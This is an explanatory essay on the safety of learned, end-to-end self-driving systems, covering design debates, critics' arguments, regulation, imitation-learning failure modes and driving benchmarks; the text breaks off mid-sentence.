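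This should help with missed objects, because the classical stack may detect a vehicle that Alpamayo misses. Mobileye seeks a similar benefit by having its cameras and its radar-lidar system each build a full model of the scene. Such duplication helps less if both systems often fail at the same time.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the choice somewhat differently in January, saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when the system is not very confident (TechInformed, 2026). A hallucination is a confident error, so it might never trigger a switch that depended on Alpamayo's own confidence. Comparing two paths does not rely on that confidence.

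The arbiter still has to decide which path is right when one stack brakes for an obstacle that the other does not detect. An arbiter that always chose the more cautious path would reproduce the phantom braking of both stacks, while one that favoured the smoother path could hit a real obstacle. Neither account gives the rule NVIDIA uses. NVIDIA describes its first car with this design, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as a supervised Level 2 vehicle, so for now a human driver provides a further check.

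### The bottleneck objection and the convergence of designs

Tesla and Wayve reply that hand-built structure eventually limits performance, because a bigger model or more data cannot recover information lost in a format a programmer designed. According to the bitter lesson, the simpler design should perform better as computing power grows.

This is a strong objection to the old chain of modules, and Waymo largely agrees with it. Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The objection is weaker against the newer designs. Waymo and GM pass learned embeddings to the planner alongside the objects, so the object list no longer limits what the planner can use.

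A checker can also hold a car back by rejecting good paths. Tesla's car entered the oncoming lane to avoid the puddle, and a checker that strictly enforced lane rules would have blocked that path. Developers can allow exceptions, but each one requires judgement about the scene, which the learned model was meant to provide. This may be why Waymo uses AI in its checking layer, although that makes the layer harder to verify.

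The designs are growing more alike. Lee thinks both camps exaggerate their differences, partly to impress investors. He argues that Waymo's system would closely resemble Tesla's or Wayve's without its sensor fusion encoder, which Waymo could delete whenever it stopped being useful. He also expects Wayve to supplement its main model with sources of information that are easier to test, if it hasn't already. According to Nikkei Business, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said at the September summit that combining rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judgement had become the mainstream approach.

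The companies still disagree most about which system should determine the car's final path. Waymo and GM let a separate check act on the learned model's path, and NVIDIA can replace that path with another, the kind of pairing Kendall distrusts.

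## The case that safety has not yet been shown

Developers disagree about how to build a learned driver, but each expects its own design to be safe enough. Two independent critics, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, think that no developer has given the public enough reason to believe its design is. Cummings directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, and Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. Neither wants to ban the cars, and Koopman says they don't have to be perfect.

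Critics claim that the driving models are unsafe, that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the models are safe, and that the companies should not judge the safety of their own models. People often treat these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others. A company might have an excellent model and publish nothing about it, and a company that published everything would still have an interest in how people read the results.

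### Cummings on guessing and judgement

Cummings came to the subject from aviation. She flew F-18s for the US Navy when computers had begun to move the aircraft's control surfaces for the pilot. In a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2026), she recalls that during her three years in those jets, one person a month died on average, always because of problems between human and machine.

In her 2023 essay in IEEE Spectrum, she compared driving models' statistical guessing to a chatbot's and concluded that the models' failures are hard to predict because developers cannot model every possibility. A car may behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved, much as a chatbot's answer changes when someone reorders the words of a prompt.

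She also concluded that a model's estimate of what is likely is no substitute for judgement. Such a model cannot assess whether its estimate is good enough to act on when information is missing. Cruise's robotaxis drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, and a firefighter once had to break a car's window to get it out of the way. In her view, human error still affects automated driving, but it now happens earlier, when people build the software, and can stay hidden until a car encounters a situation that exposes it.

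In the 2026 interview, Cummings emphasized randomness more. She said a language model gives different answers to the same question because "neural nets are nondeterministic by design", and that its creativity and its unpredictability are "two sides of the same coin". Her keynote slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, recommend using generative AI "never in safety-critical systems". Taken literally, this advice would rule out NVIDIA's Alpamayo and probably the vision-language model in Waymo's cars.

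The randomness argument is weaker than the one she made in 2023. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because developers have them choose each word partly at random, which they can turn off. A driving network can likewise produce the same path every time it receives the same input. But a car on the road never receives exactly the same input twice, so it matters more whether a small change in the scene can cause a large change in the path, as in her example of the moving sun.

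Neither version gives a failure rate, and a model that works entirely by statistical guessing could still make fewer dangerous errors than a person does. Cummings does have some direct evidence. Her team drove several recent car models in hands-free mode toward an inflatable dummy at 40 mph on a test track, repeating the test a couple of hundred times. She reports that one driver-assist system now on the market "cannot reliably detect a pedestrian". In the interview she didn't name the system or say how often it missed the dummy, and the system may not use an end-to-end model.

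A human is supposed to catch such misses in a supervised car. In another of her experiments, people drove a simulator for four hours while researchers measured their brain activity. Brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though the participants were doing the driving themselves.

### Koopman on averages and surprises

Koopman accepts that a learned driver might crash less often than people do, but denies that this would be enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public would reject such cars despite the lives saved.

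He calls a pattern like this a risk hot spot. In a less extreme example, robotaxi passengers never die but the risk to pedestrians triples. Vehicles killed 7,522 pedestrians on US roads in 2022, so the new total would be:

3 × 7,522 = 22,566 deaths a year

That is far fewer than 40,000, but people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would be in much more danger than before.

Hallucinations could easily produce hot spots, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction zones. A car with this flaw could have an excellent average record and still endanger road workers every day.

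Koopman would therefore replace the single average with a set of minimum requirements, and a car would be acceptable only if it met every one. The cars should be no worse than human drivers overall, and no identifiable group should face substantially more risk. They should avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence.

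This last rule is hard to accept in its strict form. In Koopman's example, keeping the cars off the road because of the school crossings would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. He partly concedes this, writing that saving lives overall is good and that he would start with cars that save somewhat fewer lives but meet the other requirements. He also does not consistently separate what the public will accept from what is safe. But he is right that an average can hide a dangerous flaw that engineers could fix if they knew about it.

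Koopman's other main argument is that drivers may never stop encountering new surprises. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares training a driving model to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly miss the most important result. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile.

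Many difficult situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign around. A model can be trained on data containing plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still learn very little about this difference. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's calculation has developers work through 1,000 rare situations, which assumes that the list can be finished. Koopman thinks the list is infinite for practical purposes.

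Koopman also doubts that retraining always works. He cites a March 2026 WIRED article about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes a bad habit harder to remove, but calls this speculation. If he is right, it counts against Elluswamy's claim that one network can learn from all its failures together. But the school bus problem is only one kind of failure, and Waymo's cars also represent objects explicitly and use a separate checker, so end-to-end training may not be the cause.

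When some unexpected situations arise, robotaxis contact a remote human assistant. Koopman supports this if the car can reliably detect when it needs help. He warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and a car that misreads the road with high confidence may not request help.

Asking a remote assistant for help doesn't always work either. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A remote assistant answered the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", and the robotaxi then drove past a stopped bus with its red lights on and its stop signs extended, as did three human drivers.

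Koopman counts anything underrepresented in the training data as an edge case, and says that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is one by definition. Any imperfect driver will therefore have edge cases, which makes part of this argument automatically true. As he acknowledges, what matters is how much harm the remaining edge cases do. He thinks an acceptable level of harm is "easily a decade away", but gives no calculation to support that estimate.

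### Who has to prove what

The critics' argument about the burden of proof depends less on predictions about the technology. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman complain that companies can "scale up in secrecy" and are held accountable for their cars only after a dramatic incident. They argue that in any other industry, a new technology that could kill people would face independent assessment before the public was exposed to it. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits and issue permits, but warns that US agencies have too few people who understand the technology.

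American companies certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Europe and China had basic third-party tests for autonomous vehicles by 2024, according to the engineer Henry Liu in Fortune (2024). In the United States, the regulator often steps in after the cars are on the road. Bode (2026) reports in Techdirt that NHTSA is investigating the compliance of Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, with the federal standards after Tesla deployed it in Austin.

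As a compromise, California requires a company to declare that it has "reasonably determined" that its vehicles are safe before it gets a permit, which the state can later withdraw (Northeastern Global News, 2025). The state withdrew Cruise's permit after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi then dragged the victim 20 feet to the kerb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened.

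Cruise is the best evidence that companies should not judge their own safety. The regulator stopped its cars only after a serious injury, and the company was not fully honest with the regulator. Even an honest company can choose which details to release. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, assumes that Waymo's account of a crash is the most favourable one it can give, and so credits Waymo with nothing beyond what it claims.

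Others think courts can do much of this. *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, notes that dozens of states have authorised automated driving and accepted that existing liability rules are adequate for now. Lawmakers in those states worried that special rules would create uncertainty and hold the technology back. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to avoid crashes, but a much weaker one to avoid near misses, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus when no child happens to be crossing. An injured person may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a network that outputs only a path.

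The critics' position also has a difficulty, because only a great deal of driving can show how often the rarest failures happen. A regulator that demanded this evidence in advance would never allow the driving that produces it. Koopman doesn't ask for this evidence in advance, and suggested in an older op-ed for The Hill that companies should be free to innovate as long as they justify each departure from accepted safety standards when they make it.

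### Human drivers and the cost of delay

Supporters of driverless cars reply that people drive badly too. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized". This reply is a good answer to critics who demand perfection, but Cummings and Koopman don't demand it. The reply also weakens Cummings's inference from "the model guesses" to "the model is unsafe", since human drivers make bad guesses in unfamiliar situations as well. It leaves open whether a particular model drives better or worse than people do, and it doesn't affect the claim that outsiders cannot tell. Also, unlike one person's bad habit, a flaw in a driving model is present in every car that runs it.

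A related reply is that delaying self-driving cars will lead to avoidable deaths. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that because people overrate their own driving, they are slower to adopt vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from the research organisation RAND, which compared introducing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

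The argument that waiting leads to more deaths is sound if the cars are already safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so if the cars could drive every mile with 10% fewer deaths, each year of waiting would mean 4,000 avoidable deaths. But if they were 10% worse, each year of deployment would add 4,000 deaths. The argument therefore can't be used to show that the cars are safer, because that is one of its premises. Koopman makes a similar distinction in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*. He thinks it would be hard to justify holding back cars that were 100 times safer than people until they were 1,000 times safer, but that the same reasoning doesn't carry over to cars that are roughly as safe as people, with a lot of uncertainty.

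Caution today also sacrifices fewer lives than the national death toll suggests. Waymo has driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, while Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a flawless robotaxi fleet would have saved only about three lives so far. Delay could lead to far more deaths later if it kept companies from learning what they need to know to run a large fleet. That is a reason to let careful companies keep expanding, but it does little to justify exempting them from independent checks.

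The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told a US Senate committee that Americans die on the roads because the country is careless about road safety in general, not because it is cautious about automation. Driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and neither country used robotaxis to achieve its lower death rate. Smith's argument doesn't show that delay is harmless, since a country could improve its roads and adopt safer cars at the same time.

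### What Waymo's published record answers

Waymo's published data is the hardest evidence for the critics to answer. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the company's peer-reviewed research shows 94% fewer crashes involving serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer involving injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had. If these figures are even roughly right, they refute the broad claim that cars that rely on neural networks must be unsafe. At least for Waymo, the pedestrian figure also counts against Koopman's worry that robotaxis protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

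Koopman questions how well any such record predicts future safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineering mailing list, he points out that every software update could invalidate the experience that came before it. The notes to *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), an October podcast from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, add that a good record does not prove safety in new cities or at a much larger scale. These are fair warnings, but with a gap of 94%, an update would have to be very bad to make Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. It could still introduce a new hot spot that would take a long time to show up in the average.

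Waymo's figures don't show whether other companies' systems are safe. Axios notes that companies report their data inconsistently, so their claims can't be compared on a common basis. Waymo's system is also a different kind from the ones Tesla and Wayve defend. The claim therefore still stands that outsiders cannot tell how safe most end-to-end driving models are.

Another objection is that companies judge their own safety. Gizmodo observes that much of the data behind Waymo's safety claims comes from Waymo. Peer reviewers can check how a company analysed its crashes but cannot easily check what it left out. A company with a worse record may also decide not to publish.

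## Why learned driving policies fail in rare situations

Driving models that cope with ordinary traffic sometimes fail badly when something unusual happens. Researchers have studied this most closely in models that output only a path, and have found that small errors compound and that training data contains misleading cues and too few unusual events for a network to learn from. Models that also write out their reasoning have these problems and some of their own.

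### How small errors build up

A policy that drifts away from the human recordings creates its own rare situation, on a road that a competent driver would have found ordinary. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

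T is the number of decisions in the drive, and ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. Each decision receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the extra penalty is the policy's total minus the expert's.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, so that a minute of driving contains 600, and its error rate is 1 in 10,000. The limit is then:

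600² × 1/10,000 = 36

If a driving model makes 600 decisions in a minute, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each one, the chance of at least one mistake in that minute is about 6%. In the worst case, the mistake comes at the start and makes all 600 decisions bad, so the expected number of bad decisions is about 36. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, the expected number would be only 0.06.

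To get close to the smaller figure, developers have to train the policy differently. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings and let it drive. They then ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the policy reached, add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. With enough rounds of this, and some technical conditions on the training loss, the limit becomes:

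extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learned policies themselves reach, and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the constant left out, the result is 0.06.

Both figures are bounds, not predictions. Some artificial problems reach the first bound, but the actual figure is lower on most roads. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, although a drifting policy probably faces harder situations than the expert did. The constant in the second formula could easily be larger than 0.06.

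The term u matters most for safety because it makes DAgger's guarantee weakest where mistakes are most dangerous. If a car drifts slightly on an empty road, an expert could correct it within a few decisions, so u is small. If the drift has put the car in front of an oncoming truck, even an expert may be unable to recover. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that u can grow as large as T, in which case the second limit is also 36.

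DAgger is also awkward to use with real cars. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that developers may be unable to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy reaches. This is one reason developers use simulated teachers and artificial disturbances, as comma.ai does.

According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), error growth with the square of T, the length of the drive, is the worst case when a policy picks from a list of separate actions, and a different training loss may remove the dependence on T altogether. But steering angles are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with T, even in a system that is stable in itself. The same paper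 offers some evidence that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. This is encouraging for a company with a large fleet, though human driving logs contain few recoveries from errors.

### Learning the wrong cue

Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two identical networks trained on recordings of a human driver. One sees an image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard hidden. Both copy the recordings accurately, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. Learning a cue that accompanies an action instead of the action's cause is known as causal confusion.

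De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard light thought experiment in simple video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, a network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent positions matched held-out recordings better than a policy without them. On the simulated road, the policy with the positions covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, but those counts varied so much that the difference is weak evidence by itself.

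*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version of this failure, the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action. This is usually correct, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, but it is wrong when a driver should start to brake. A copycat policy can therefore have a very low average error and still fail in the few seconds when the car most needs to change what it is doing.

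Relying on a false cue can also keep a car from moving off. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated driving in which a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame. The network associated low speed with not accelerating and had trouble starting again after a stop, which they called the inertia problem. The share of test drives that failed because the car sat still rose as they added training data. Their network was small by today's standards and learned from a single simulated town, and they reduced the problem by also training it to predict its speed from the camera image. Still, the experiment shows how more data of the same kind can strengthen a network's reliance on a false cue.

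The best-known evidence of this shortcut in newer models comes from nuScenes, a collection of real drives that researchers long used for open-loop tests. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) introduced a "blind" planner with no cameras or other view of the road. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent motion and a navigation command such as "turn left".

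Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a stricter version of the blind planner, which used the car's motion data without cameras or its past path. Over three seconds, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD, which used cameras as well as the motion data. The two had the same collision rate. The blind planner did this well mainly because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. However, it hit the edge of the road more often than UniAD.

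A blind planner's success doesn't prove that models with cameras ignore them, so Li and colleagues blanked every camera image going into VAD, another end-to-end model. VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet the average error of its path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Their conclusion that its planning was largely unaffected is a little too strong, because its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the cameras mattered in those extra collisions. Even so, a planner that can't see the road should do far worse.

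Halving the speed reading given to VAD also raised its path error to 3.19 metres. Some of this reliance on speed is legitimate, since any planner needs the car's speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds.

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the network. They blame designs that mix the car's motion into the picture of the scene early, which lets the planner "drive by inertia". Their model, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from a picture of the scene built without the car's motion, another that plans mainly from that motion, and a component that combines the two plans. In three tests, they gave AdaptiveAD and VAD false speed readings.

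AdaptiveAD did better than VAD throughout, but it still depended heavily on the speed reading. When the reading was zero, AdaptiveAD's score on the NAVSIM benchmark fell from 86.4 to 61.4, while VAD's fell from 81.2 to 51.5. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, the share of routes completed fell from 19.2% to 5.8% for AdaptiveAD and from 16.9% to 3.5% for VAD. On nuScenes, VAD's path error grew about ninefold, which Tang and colleagues describe as a catastrophic collapse, but AdaptiveAD's error also grew almost ninefold from a lower starting point. AdaptiveAD's advantage was clearest with an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, where its error was about a third of VAD's.

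These experiments show how a car could hit a stopped truck that its own network had detected. If the planner mostly extends the car's current motion, a correct detection may have little effect on the path. The experiments don't predict crashes, because real speed sensors seldom fail in the way tested.

### Too few examples and too many right answers

Some events are so rare that a network hardly learns from them. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched about 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult situations, such as furniture in the road or complicated roadworks. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, which left roughly 0.03% of the original mileage.

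Training normally minimises the average error over all the data, and such a small share barely affects an average. Suppose the model's error is ten times as large in these situations as in ordinary driving:

0.9997 × 1 + 0.0003 × 10 = 1.0027

The model's average error is then only 0.27% higher than if it handled rare situations as well as everything else. A tiny improvement in lane-keeping would lower the average as much as fixing every rare situation. Developers can give the rare clips more weight in training, but the clips have little in common. Xu and colleagues' examples include a flock of birds and a falling scooter, and training on one may teach a network little about the other.

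In simulation, Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their network reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. They also trained two networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One was more likely to run into the cars ahead, while the other often stopped even when there was no danger. This suggests that when the training data fits more than one braking rule, chance can determine whether a model tends to miss obstacles or brake unnecessarily.

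The averaging that makes a car creep forward at a junction can be much more dangerous in an emergency. Suppose an object is lying in the middle of the lane. Half the drivers in the training data steer 1.5 metres to the left of it and half steer 1.5 metres to the right. The path with the smallest squared error is the mean:

(−1.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 0

That path goes straight into the object, although no driver in the data hit it. Models that generate several candidate paths can avoid this, but only if they have learned to generate a good path and rank it first. Learning to do both requires examples, and there are few from rare situations.

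The same difficulty affects testing. If the recorded driver went left, a test that measures distance from the recording will penalise a model that safely goes right. For Waymo's public dataset, Xu and colleagues therefore had experts rate three different paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment in each clip. A model scores well if its path is close to one the experts rated highly. The dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, all from the rare 0.03%.

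### What the benchmarks measure

NAVSIM, now the most widely used benchmark for these models, was meant to be harder to pass without looking. Its designers took real drives and filtered out the trivial scenes, leaving about 103,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. The model plans once, and a simple simulation follows the plan for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

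score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The first two terms multiply everything else, so causing a crash or leaving the road can reduce a scene's score to zero. The results are averages over all scenes, scaled to 100. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8.

The best models have caught up with that figure. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists EvaDrive at 94.9. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes another leading model, DrivoR, as close to human performance, with a score of 93.7. But DrivoR scores 99.0 on the collision component, while human drivers score 100. If each collision counts as a zero, that is about 120 collisions in 12,000 four-second scenes, or about one every seven minutes. This rate can't be converted to collisions per mile on a real road, because the scenes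 are selected and the other traffic in them can't react. But it does show that a model can come close to the human score overall and still be much less safe.

Bench2Drive is stricter because it is closed-loop. It tests models on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, five for each of 44 kinds of situation. The highest success rate in Yang and colleagues' survey is 73.7%, by TakeVLA, which is built on a language model. EvaDrive, which scored better than humans on NAVSIM, completed only 40.5% of the routes. A program with direct access to the simulator's data completed 92.3%, so most of the models' failures seem to arise when they have to work from images.

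The model Poutine has the best result in the survey on Waymo's clips of rare events, scoring 7.99 out of 10. This dataset is the most relevant of the three because every clip shows a real and unusual event. But the test is open-loop, and how many of the paths would have ended in a crash can't be determined from the average score.

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) checks these benchmarks by replacing the DrivoR planner's view of the current scene with stored information from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The planner could therefore use the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but it received no information about the vehicles and pedestrians present. Another version had neither cameras nor memories, only the car's own motion and a navigation command.

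| Test | With cameras | With memories only | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, original version (score) | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, newer version, hard scenes (score) | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop (score) | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with road users added (score) | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive (routes completed) | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the planner that could not detect any traffic came within three points of the one that could. Löwens and colleagues explain that the human driver had often started braking before the scene began, so the car's initial motion indicated what was about to happen. The planner that could not detect traffic also drove more slowly in places that are usually busy, which is enough to avoid most collisions over four seconds. DrivoR's own high score probably did not come from memorising the test locations, because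 when Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of the version with cameras, its results there did not get worse.

The result also casts doubt on the popular remedy of testing models on harder scenes. Yang and colleagues recommend harder sets, including the one in the second row of the table, because leading models now have such similar NAVSIM scores. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) likewise presents this set as better at separating strong models from weak ones. The best score on it in the survey is 52.0, which leaves room for improvement. But the planner without cameras lost less than two points on this set, so a better score need not come from a better response to traffic.

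The gap widened in closed-loop tests where the car had to deal with other road users. In RealEngine, a simulator with realistic images, the planner with memories did worse than the planner with no information about the scene when testers added extra vehicles. Perhaps it was more likely to drive along a road that had been clear before. There were only 21 such tests, so this may be chance. A longer drive isn't enough by itself to widen the gap. In another closed-loop simulator, on mostly straight routes, the planner with memories scored 32.2 and the one with cameras scored 36.4.

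Löwens and colleagues had to build their own version of DrivoR for Bench2Drive, and another team's version might have scored higher than 30.5%. But EvaDrive shows a similar contrast. A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a model will react properly to something unexpected.

### Whether more data reduces rare failures

More data improves driving models' average performance fairly predictably. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, found that prediction error fell as a power law with the computing power used in training, meaning that each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion. Lower error also led to better closed-loop driving, but the experiments covered too narrow a range to establish whether that improvement also follows a power law. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises a study by Naumann and others, in which end-to-end models improved by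 a roughly constant amount in both open-loop and closed-loop tests each time the training data grew by the same factor.

These are good results for Elluswamy's argument that data makes a single network better. But they concern overall performance, which can improve even if rare failures do not. Suppose a model has 99 ordinary failures and 1 rare one over some distance, and more data removes 90% of the ordinary failures and none of the rare ones:

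9.9 + 1 = 10.9

Total failures have fallen by 89%, but the number of dangerous failures in rare situations is unchanged, so their share of the total has risen from 1% to about 9%.

The evidence suggests that the choice of data matters more than the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a large study by Zheng and others, which found that adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding randomly chosen ones. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulations, most of the best results came from 10 hours of training data, and training on all 100 hours often made no difference or made the network worse, particularly in dense traffic and unfamiliar surroundings. Their data came from one small simulated town and lacked variety, so a modern fleet should do much better.

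Like OpenDriveLab, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* predicts little benefit from more routine driving data. It proposes scoring each clip by how dangerous it is, how uncertain the model is about it, and how much it differs from the existing training data. Because hallucinations are confident errors, the clips that cause them may score too low on uncertainty.

Failures in rare situations probably decrease as developers add data, but more slowly than average failures unless developers search for relevant clips. None of these findings directly shows that a model also improves in kinds of situations for which nobody collected data.

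### What closed-loop and reinforcement learning can add

Letting a policy act and face the consequences corrects its reliance on misleading cues better than training it on more recordings. De Haan and colleagues trained a network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learned many possible driving rules at once. They then let it act under different rules and compared the rewards, or asked an expert about the situations in which the rules disagreed most. A rule that depends on the brake light does badly once the policy has to brake for itself. This approach found the right causes with far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger needed. But the tests involved simple games and control tasks, where a failed attempt does no harm.

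In a common form of reinforcement learning after imitation, the model generates several paths for the same scene, and a program scores each one for safety, progress and comfort. Training then makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely. This addresses several weaknesses of imitation. The model can learn not to average two good paths, since the result may be a bad one, and in a closed-loop simulator it can learn to recover from its own drift.

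The method can learn from a group of paths only if some score better than others. Suppose a model generates eight paths around an overturned trailer and all eight hit it. Every path scores zero, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning cannot improve a behaviour that the model never tries, and that a model trained by imitation tends to stay close to what human drivers did. The same limit applies if developers leave the model unchanged and have a second program choose the best of many paths, because all of them may be bad. In routine scenes, every path does well, so the model again learns nothing.

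Researchers have found several ways to address this. One model generates paths for each of several intentions to make the paths more varied. Others learn from moments when a human driver took over, or from examples of recovery after a mistake. TakeVLA, the leader on Bench2Drive, uses human takeovers, which suggests that records of failure are especially useful. However, Yang and colleagues' tables show only final scores, not how much training on takeovers contributed to them.

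Developers often use the NAVSIM benchmark score as the reward in training and then report the same score as the result. Some of the progress on that benchmark may therefore come from training on the test's own definition of good driving. A combined score can also rise because the model improves on an easy component, such as comfort, while handling dangerous situations no better.

Reinforcement learning in a generated world also requires the simulated traffic to behave realistically when the car does something new. Yang and colleagues argue that simulating collisions and other drivers' reactions accurately matters more here than image quality. If simulated drivers always make way, a policy will learn to pull out in front of them.

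This kind of training therefore seems able to reduce rare failures that developers have already found and can reproduce, which imitation alone does badly. It helps less with failures that nobody has thought to simulate. Yang and colleagues note that most developers still use takeovers and near misses as a fixed dataset for a single round of training. They would prefer a continuing cycle, in which developers turn each new failure into training material and then retest the improved model in the same kind of situation.

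## False objects and false reasons in driving models that use language

Driving data contains few examples of any one rare situation, so some developers, including Waymo, try to supply the missing knowledge with a vision-language model trained on a wide range of images and text.

Developers also want written reasons that people can check. NVIDIA says a car should choose its path "in a way developers can inspect, validate and trust". The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* calls this as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one, because a car that gives a reason for a swerve is easier to certify and defend. But a written reason helps with this only if it describes the road accurately and matches how the car drives, and the reasons language models write often do neither.

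### How Alpamayo turns images into a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 (originally Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5 have 10 billion parameters each, and Alpamayo 2 Super, which followed in August 2026, has 34 billion. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page, these models run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, on November 10. It has 2 billion parameters and can run on NVIDIA's in-car computer.

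The technical report *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains the basic design. The model takes in recent camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes a text instruction. It cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, then merges every four squares into one token. For an image of 448 by 280 pixels, this gives:

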